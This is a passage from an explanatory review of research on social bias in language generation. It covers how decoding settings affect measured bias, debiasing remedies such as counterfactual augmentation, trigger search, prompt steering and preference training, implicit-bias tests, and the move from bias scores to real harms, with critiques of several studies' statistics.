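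Group fairness has a milder version of the problem, because each country has ten texts instead of one. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) shows that many summaries of differences between groups are too high on average, even when a system performs equally well for everyone, and that the error is worst when some groups have little data. Gendered-word scores probably have this problem too, because more varied text contains more rare words, and a word that occurs only a few times can easily appear near "she" and not "he" by chance.

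The experiment therefore doesn't establish that beam search is less biased than sampling. The comparison of regard is sounder because it rests on many more texts, but the top-k texts were generated at a temperature of 0.7, and the survey mentions no such adjustment for nucleus sampling. Either the sampling method or the temperature could have caused the difference.

### Changing one setting at a time

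Dhamala, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *An Analysis of the Effects of Decoding Algorithms on Fairness*, varied k, p and temperature separately. The 2021 survey had already compared the decoding methods at one setting each, as they acknowledge, so their abstract's claim that the effect of decoding on fairness is unstudied is an overstatement. Kai-Wei Chang is an author of both papers.

The team gave GPT-2 and the larger GPT-Neo an expanded set of the 2019 regard prompts and sentence openings from Wikipedia, and generated 100 texts per prompt. More diverse text was more often negative, with correlations above 0.83. Gaps between groups usually narrowed as diversity rose, because texts about the better-treated group worsened faster. When the team raised GPT-2's temperature, negative regard rose from 15.6% to 28.1% of texts about women and from 26.6% to 32.9% of texts about men, so the gap fell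 from 11 points to less than 5. Raising the temperature was enough by itself to reproduce the survey's pattern.

The choice of decoding settings could also reverse a result. With GPT-2, the group with the less negative sentiment switched from Christians to Muslims at a p of about 0.65. Dhamala and colleagues concluded that no decoding method is best, since each can reach about the same balance of quality, diversity and bias with enough tuning. They also listed the decoding settings used in ten fairness papers and found that three, including the 2019 study that introduced regard, didn't report any.

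The survey reports no strong link between these measures and human ratings of text quality. For temperature this is hard to accept, because three of the four correlations were between −0.84 and −0.88. In those cases better text was less negative, so some of the negativity at high temperatures may come from lower text quality.

### Temperature in newer models

Studies from 2025 and 2026 differ on how temperature affects bias. In some, models write programs that make decisions about people. *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code* (Rabbi, Ling and colleagues, 2026) counted a program as biased if changing only a protected attribute, such as gender, changed its result. Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.2 raised CodeLlama's rate of biased programs from 28.5% to 65.2%, but reduced the rate for Google's codechat-bison from 40.1% to 19.4%. Claude 3 Haiku was most biased at 0.8. All four models tested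 were old by 2026.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?*, found a smaller effect in Llama 3.1 8B. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut the share of biased programs from 51% to 43%, but code quality also declined. Qwen3-8B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, stayed at 62–64% throughout.

Low temperatures move a model towards its most likely text, which may or may not be biased. This could explain why the models differ. CodeLlama's increase in bias still looks odd, since most of its programs at a temperature of 1.0 were unbiased. It may have happened because the biased programs were very similar to each other, while the unbiased ones varied so much that each one was unlikely.

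The results for decisions and opinions are no more consistent:

- *FAIRGAMER* (2025) tests decisions by video-game characters. Raising DeepSeek-V3.2's temperature from 0 to 1 improved its fairness score by about 5% at most.
- *LLMs on Trial* (2025) reports significant bias in simulated court judgments at both 0 and 1, with noticeably less at 1. Random variation makes the same bias harder to detect, so part of that drop may not be real.
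- Yin and Huang saw no clear pattern. On their scale, where 100 means no bias, Llama 3.2 3B went from 76.9 at a temperature of 0.2 to 53.5 at 0.6 and back up to 62.6 at 0.8.
- Pandey and Chhetri (2026) tested seven models on stereotypes from Nepal. As temperature rose from 0 to 1, the models' preference for stereotyped statements over their opposites increased from 36% to 43% of pairs. Raising p had a similar effect.

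Pandey and Chhetri also reported that 74–75.5% of the models' own sentence completions were stereotyped, whatever the temperature. That number can't be right as they define it. A completion counts as stereotyped only if its similarity to a stereotyped sentence is above 0.7, so if 74% of completions counted, the average similarity would be at least 0.52, but the paper gives an average of 0.22. Their evidence that decoding doesn't change this kind of bias is therefore weak.

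These studies give no reason to expect a particular temperature to make models fairer in general. But a result at one setting may not hold at another, as the CodeLlama figures show.

### Do unsure systems "go with the majority"?

In a 2019 article from USC's Viterbi School of Engineering, Peng said AI systems can amplify society's biases because "when they're unsure about something, they will go with the majority". Peng gave the example of a system that learns from its data that most nurses are women, and then translates text about a male nurse as if the nurse were a woman.

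This describes greedy search well, which turns the 40% chance of "nurse" in the table above into a certainty. It also fits translation, where systems generally use some form of beam search. But it doesn't apply to a model that samples from all its probabilities at a temperature of 1. Such a model writes "nurse" 40% of the time, so decoding adds no bias to what the model has learned.

Changing how words are chosen can have little effect on bias in practice. Che, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Unmasked?*, had Qwen2.5-7B write stories about people in 60 occupations. Women were the main characters in 78.6% of the stories at a temperature of 1 and 81.7% with greedy search. The changes could be larger within individual occupations, with increases in some partly offset by decreases in others.

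Che and colleagues mainly studied diffusion language models, which start with a row of blanks and fill in a few at each step, not necessarily from left to right. Decoding therefore involves choosing which words to keep as well as which to draw. By default, the model LLaDA draws a word for every blank and keeps the ones it gave the highest probabilities. Suppose it gives "he" 60% and "she" 40% for some blank. If it draws "she", the lower probability makes that word less likely to be kept, and the model may draw again for that blank at the next step. They estimated that this multiplies the odds of the more likely word by about 2.3, which would reduce the chance of "she" from 40% to 22%.

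They then compared the share of women in the stories with the probability that the model gave to a woman before it had written anything:

log-odds(share of women) = α + β × log-odds(model's probability)

If the stories follow the model, α is 0 and β is 1. LLaDA's default procedure had a β of 1.80, so it exaggerated the model's leanings, as Peng's remark would suggest.

In the most striking example of the opposite effect, LLaDA gave a female manager a probability of 66%, but only 21% of its stories about managers had one. Going with the majority would have pushed the share above 66%. The likely reason is a second effect found by Che and colleagues. The default procedure fills in the words it is most confident about first, and these tend to make a man more likely by the time it reaches the first pronoun. This effect appears in the equation as an α of −0.79. Even so, the equation predicts about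 60% women for an occupation that starts at 66%, so managers are an extreme case.

The second effect grew when the model filled in more words at a time to work faster. For occupations where LLaDA started out roughly balanced, the share of men rose from 55% with one word at a time to 80% with four. Raising the temperature didn't solve the problem, since β stayed above 1.4 at every setting from 0.3 to 1.3. The study covers only three fairly small diffusion models, all in English. But it gives much stronger evidence than the 2021 experiment that decoding can add bias of its own, because it compares the stories with the model's own probabilities.

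## Which remedies and open problems did the survey set out, and what has become of them?

*Societal Biases in Language Generation* sorts remedies by when they act. Some change the training data, some change the training process, and others steer a finished model's output as it generates text. Steering needs no further training and works with any existing model, so Sheng and colleagues thought it a promising alternative, although few people had tried it.

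### Changing the data or the training

The usual data method is counterfactual data augmentation. A developer lists pairs of words such as "he" and "she", then adds a copy of each training example with those words swapped. For example, if the data contains "The doctor said he was late", the developer adds "The doctor said she was late". Male and female doctors then appear equally often in the training data, so the model should be less likely to associate the word "doctor" with men.

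Researchers had used the method for dialogue and translation, but Sheng and colleagues considered it an open question whether data methods would work as well for open-ended text. They also doubted that one standard dataset could suit every group and every definition of bias. Gender is easier to handle than class or disability because English has many matching pairs of gendered words and no similarly neat list for the other two.

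Training methods often add a penalty for unequal output to the quantity that training tries to make small. A simple version is

loss = prediction error + λ × |log(P(she) / P(he))|

where λ sets how much equality counts against accuracy. If the model gives "she" a probability of 0.1 and "he" 0.4, the penalty is 1.39λ, and it falls to zero when the two are equal. The penalty covers only the inequality that someone wrote into it. A developer who later discovers a religious bias has to write a new penalty and train again, which Sheng and colleagues called costly and impractical. Most researchers who trained models from scratch this way used small ones.

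### Trigger phrases

The same four researchers had already built a steering method. In *Towards Controllable Biases in Language Generation*, Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2020) searched for a "trigger", a string of tokens that makes a model write more favourably about two groups when it precedes a prompt. The search has four steps:

1. Start with a placeholder such as "the the the the the the".
2. Pair prompts about each group, such as "The woman was described as", with the 302 labelled texts from the 2019 regard study.
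3. Calculate how probable the model finds each text after the placeholder and prompt. Use the gradient, which estimates how a change of token would affect the score below, to pick a better token for each position.
4. Repeat until no replacement raises the score.

The score to maximise is

score = sum over both groups of [L(positive) + L(neutral) − L(negative)]

where L is the total log-probability of the texts with that level of regard. It rewards favourable text about both groups and contains no term for the gap between them. The team found that the gap usually shrank anyway. A search took one to two hours on a single graphics card.

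With GPT-2, the triggers narrowed the gap in negative regard for all three pairs of groups. The team then tested DialoGPT, a dialogue model, on questions about people with typically Black or White names. Average regard rose from 0.30 to 0.53 for the Black names and from 0.37 to 0.52 for the White ones. For names that the trigger search hadn't used, the gap fell from 0.08 to 0.02.

The evidence for the original gap is weaker than the paper suggests. The team split the names at random 100 times, and the resulting gaps had a standard deviation of 0.03. A gap of 0.07 is therefore about 2.3 standard deviations from zero, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance roughly 2% of the time. The paper reports 22.7 standard deviations and a probability of about 10⁻¹¹⁴, probably because the team divided by the standard error of the average split. The evidence that the trigger made the text more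 positive is stronger than the evidence that it made the text more equal.

According to the survey, the weakness of steering is that it can push a model into degenerate text, so researchers should also check coherence, fluency and relevance. Human raters found GPT-2's grammar nearly perfect with or without a trigger, but the relevance of the triggered text is more doubtful. After a trigger that began with "MIT", DialoGPT described a woman called Shanice as a professor at MIT. After another that contained "Leica" and "natureconservancy", GPT-2 filled its texts about Black and White people with words about photography and nature. Some of the reduction in bias may therefore come from changing the subject.

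Other researchers applied the trigger search as a remedy for bias in *ROBBIE* (2023). A set of slides, *Towards Resource Efficient and Interpretable Bias Mitigation in Natural Language Generation*, compares it with a newer technique that steers a model using paired "expert" and "anti-expert" models. The newer technique preserved language ability better but shifted bias less. In practice, the trigger search doesn't work with closed models, because it needs gradients from inside the model and companies don't provide them.

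### Steering a model through text alone

Newer methods avoid that restriction. In *Decoding-Time Debiasing via Process Reward Models*, Raheem (2026) used a second model, GPT-4o-mini, as a judge and instructed it to score each word from 0 to 1 for fairness and for fluency. The term "process reward model" comes from mathematics, where such a model checks each step of a solution. In the most successful version, the writing model proposes a word, and if the word scores below 0.8 for fairness, the judge explains the problem and the writing model tries again, up to five times.

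On 100 English sentences with one missing word, this raised GPT-4o-mini's average fairness score from 0.52 to 0.92. Three smaller models improved by 0.34 to 0.36. The free-text test used ten prompts, each continued for 20 words. There, GPT-4o-mini's score rose only from 0.46 to about 0.65, and the smaller models lost much of their fluency.

These scores probably exaggerate the improvement, because the judge that decides when to stop revising also scores the result, so the method optimises for the same measure used to evaluate it. No people checked the scores. In one example about a surgeon, a continuation with "him" scored 0.3 and one with "her" scored 1. A system that made every surgeon a woman could do very well on this test while still treating men and women unequally.

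Simply asking a model to be fair is less reliable. Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, had models decide which of two people a pronoun refers to, as in "The carpenter phoned the nurse because she was late". For each occupation, they measured how much more often the model chose it with one gender of pronoun than the other, then averaged the sizes of these differences. These are results for Llama 3 8B:

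| Addition to the prompt | Average bias | Correlation with original bias |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.8% | 0.98 |
| Instruction to avoid bias | 25.8% | 0.96 |
| Explain stereotypes before answering | 29.0% | 0.97 |
| Answer with neutral placeholders first | 5.7% | 0.69 |
| Statement that most people in an occupation are of the less typical gender | 9.3% | −0.47 |

The last column correlates the pattern of bias across occupations under each remedy with the pattern when the model simply predicts the next words. A remedy can reduce bias and still have a high correlation, because halving the bias in every occupation would leave the correlation at 1. The negative value means the statement about occupations tended to reverse the stereotypes. Neutral placeholders worked far better than a plain instruction, but Sivakumar and colleagues found no prompt that worked consistently across models, tasks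 and groups.

They also tried something close to data balancing inside the prompt. Llama's average bias fell to 15.1% when the prompt included 100 worked examples that contradicted stereotypes, mostly about the occupations where the model was most biased. The average was about 30% with 100 stereotyped examples instead.

The survey argued for steering mainly because it was convenient, and it still is, since anyone who can send text to a model can now try it. But all of these gender results come from choices between two occupations, and Raheem's free-text results are too few to show that steering works on the open-ended writing that the survey was about.

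### Better data, and the cost of a narrow fix

Sheng and colleagues ended with four open problems: curating data with bias in mind, understanding trade-offs, learning interactively and continuously, and focusing on harm.

Sheng and colleagues wanted data with more viewpoints from more groups, and test sets that went beyond two genders. Sivakumar and colleagues still used a test with two genders and American occupations, and called for better tests. Raheem's benchmark is half in Urdu, which helps a little. Progress on training data is harder to judge because developers seldom disclose what data they use, as Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025) note in *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*.

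On trade-offs, Sheng and colleagues asked whether a mitigation method works across many biases and contexts, and whether it preserves qualities such as fluency and diversity. They also warned that reducing one bias might worsen another, and said that nobody had studied this effect comprehensively. Chand, Baca and Ferrara did so for gender, race, religion and profession in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation* (2025).

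The researchers tried four remedies. Two remove a "bias direction" from the model's internal activity, one in a single layer and the other in five. The researchers find this direction by comparing the activity for pairs such as "He is" and "She is". The third remedy adds an instruction to the prompt. The fourth, BiasEdit, adjusts a small part of the model until stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences are equally likely under it. This avoids retraining the whole model, but each bias needs its own edit. The researchers applied each remedy to ten models and four targets, for a total of 160 interventions.

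The test was StereoSet, which offers three continuations of a sentence. After "My neighbor is Hispanic", they are "He doesn't speak English", "He went to college and is a teacher" and "Dogs have funny tails". Coherence (C) is the percentage of cases in which the model prefers at least one of the sensible continuations to the irrelevant one. The stereotype score (S) is the percentage in which it prefers the stereotype to its opposite, so 50 is ideal. The combined score is

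C × min(S, 100 − S) / 50

A model with a coherence of 90 and a stereotype score of 60 gets 90 × 40/50 = 72.

The combined score rose significantly on the targeted bias in 20.6% of interventions and fell significantly in 31.5% of the 480 checks on other biases. These falls may not confirm the survey's warning, because the combined score also falls when a model becomes less coherent. Remedies aimed at race lowered the score for profession by an average of 3.20 points, about as much as remedies aimed at profession itself (3.16). That looks more like general damage to the model than one bias growing as another shrinks.

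Most of the remedies didn't work well enough to test the warning clearly. BiasEdit reduced the targeted stereotype score in 72.5% of runs, but the other three did so in only 35% to 45%. Chand and colleagues also trained BiasEdit on StereoSet examples, which may have inflated its result. They still found many individual cases in which the targeted stereotypes weakened and others grew stronger, so the problem can happen, but how often it does is uncertain.

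The models had only 1 to 7 billion parameters, and the smaller ones generally lost more coherence. Critics have questioned whether StereoSet's sentences describe real, harmful stereotypes. Its religion section has only 78 examples, so changing one answer moves a score by more than a point. The models also only rated ready-made sentences and generated no text. Developers should still test for other biases after fixing one, but these percentages are a poor guide to how a large chatbot would behave.

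### Learning from people's judgements

The survey's third open problem was to build a system that could learn over time from "diverse opinions" of which texts are fair, across many tasks. Preference training, which became standard afterwards, partly fits that description. In its best-known form, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and further training steers the first model towards answers the second rates highly. A later variant, direct preference optimisation, trains on the comparisons without the second model. Constitutional AI replaces some of the human judgements with a model's own critiques, based on written principles.

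Like the proposal, preference training learns from judgements of whole answers and works across tasks. But it usually combines people's judgements into a single reward, which tends to average out disagreement about fairness. The judgements are mostly about general quality or harmlessness, and fairness is a small part of either. Developers can collect new feedback for the next version, but the model people are using does not normally learn from each objection.

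*Preconditioned Test-Time Adaptation for Out-of-Distribution Debiasing in Narrative Generation* (Shen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) came closer to continuous learning. Its system checks each segment of a story with toxicity detectors, and when the score passes a threshold, it trains a small add-on to the model on safe text before continuing. With prompts chosen for toxicity, the average bias score fell only from 0.452 to 0.443. Human raters judged two of 20 texts biased, against three of 20 for the unmodified model, which is no evidence of a difference. The system also discards its updates after each session and learns from detectors rather than from the human opinions that the survey called for.

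### Bias after preference training

Preference training seems to reduce obvious bias. OpenAI's study of user names found several times more harmful stereotypes in ChatGPT models before than after the final stage of training, which normally includes preference training. *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2024) tested 77 models with sentence openings such as "We are". Nearly all the models without preference training produced completions that favoured the speaker's group and disparaged others, but only some of the models with it did.

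Less direct tests give a worse picture. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, first confirmed that GPT-4 did well on existing tests. It answered "not enough info" to 98% of BBQ's ambiguous questions, and its open-ended texts about different groups had similar sentiment. They then adapted a psychological test of automatic associations. The model receives a shuffled list of words and must write one of two group labels, such as "black" or "white", after each:

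bias = (share of the first label's words that fit the stereotype) + (share of the second label's words that fit it) − 1

In one answer, GPT-4 put "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones, which gives the maximum bias score of 1. Across eight models, nearly all of them preference-trained, Bai and colleagues found bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes. They also asked the models to make decisions. For example, GPT-4 wrote profiles of a Black and a White candidate, then tended to recommend the White one for an executive job and the Black one for a secretarial job. The decisions were less biased than the word lists, and the models refused to make about a fifth of them.

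Some of the most extreme word-list results may reflect associations with colours as well as with people. English has long used "black" and "dark" in unfavourable expressions, and the bias was weaker when African names replaced those words. The test also forces the model to divide words between two groups, which the earlier comparisons of question formats showed can increase bias. The hiring results are harder to dismiss because they concern people and a plausible use of the model.

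Researchers disagree about what the training contributes. *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) reports that it suppresses explicit bias but has only a limited effect on implicit bias. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, found that it makes implicit racial bias worse. They also found that in ambiguous contexts, the early layers of preference-trained models represent race less than those of versions without this training, which probably means that safeguards don't activate. Strengthening the representation of race reduced the bias, which supports their explanation, but a model that doesn't represent race may partly be responding to "black" as a colour.

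Sivakumar and colleagues compared models before and after instruction tuning, a related stage in which a model learns to follow requests. Average bias fell from 40.9% to 34.1% in Mistral 7B and from 30.9% to 29.5% in Falcon 40B, and the pattern across occupations hardly changed. Stereotypes can also appear when a request mentions no group. One prompt in *Laissez-Faire Harms* (2024) asks for a short story about an American social worker who helps a client. In some of the study's example stories, a character's class or occupation makes them the saviour of someone else.

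Most of the models in these studies date from 2023 to 2025, so it is uncertain how much bias remains in the strongest models of late 2026.

### From bias scores to harm

The last open problem was that researchers cited the harms of bias to justify their work but rarely studied those harms. Sheng and colleagues suggested making harm reduction the goal, so that better scores would mean fewer people were harmed.

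Harvey, Sheng and colleagues later studied this problem by interviewing 12 practitioners who test commercial systems about how they measure representational harm. Most worked at large technology companies or AI start-ups. No more than two of them used any given published dataset, metric or tool, and all 12 had rejected some because they didn't fit the system being tested. One needed tests for the workplace but had found only tests for ordinary chat. Another examined a dataset meant to measure gender bias in hate speech detection and found that many samples merely contained gendered words.

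Half the participants were uncomfortable using public test sets because a model may have trained on the answers. Even a valid score could be hard to use. One participant said "you end up with a number" and must then decide when it becomes a problem. Some gave low priority to measuring harms they had no clear way to fix. Few people accepted the invitation to be interviewed, so the interviews can't show how common these problems are. But they suggest that a new benchmark will be of little use unless its makers explain what a bad score means and what to do about it.

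Sheng also co-wrote *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025), which classifies these harms using a philosophical theory of what people do by saying things. The classification could make measurements more precise, but researchers would still have to find out what happens to the people concerned.

The 2025 paper *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* measured one such effect. The researchers prompted GPT-3.5 to write stereotyped, neutral or counter-stereotyped descriptions of characters, then recorded readers' decisions. Stereotyped text increased readers' gender bias, neutral text removed it and counter-stereotyped text reversed it. The survey had found this kind of evidence missing. But the experiments covered decisions within one task, and the researchers controlled the bias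 in the text, so the results can't show how much harm everyday use causes.

Interviews can reveal harms that no one thought to test for. In *I Don't Trust it, but I Use it*, a study of disabled people's use of generative AI, a woman who runs a youth conference said that ChatGPT had written captions containing slang she thought would offend Black teenagers. Another participant asked what a string of Python code would do and got useful answers in English and Japanese, but the Spanish answer was about snakes.
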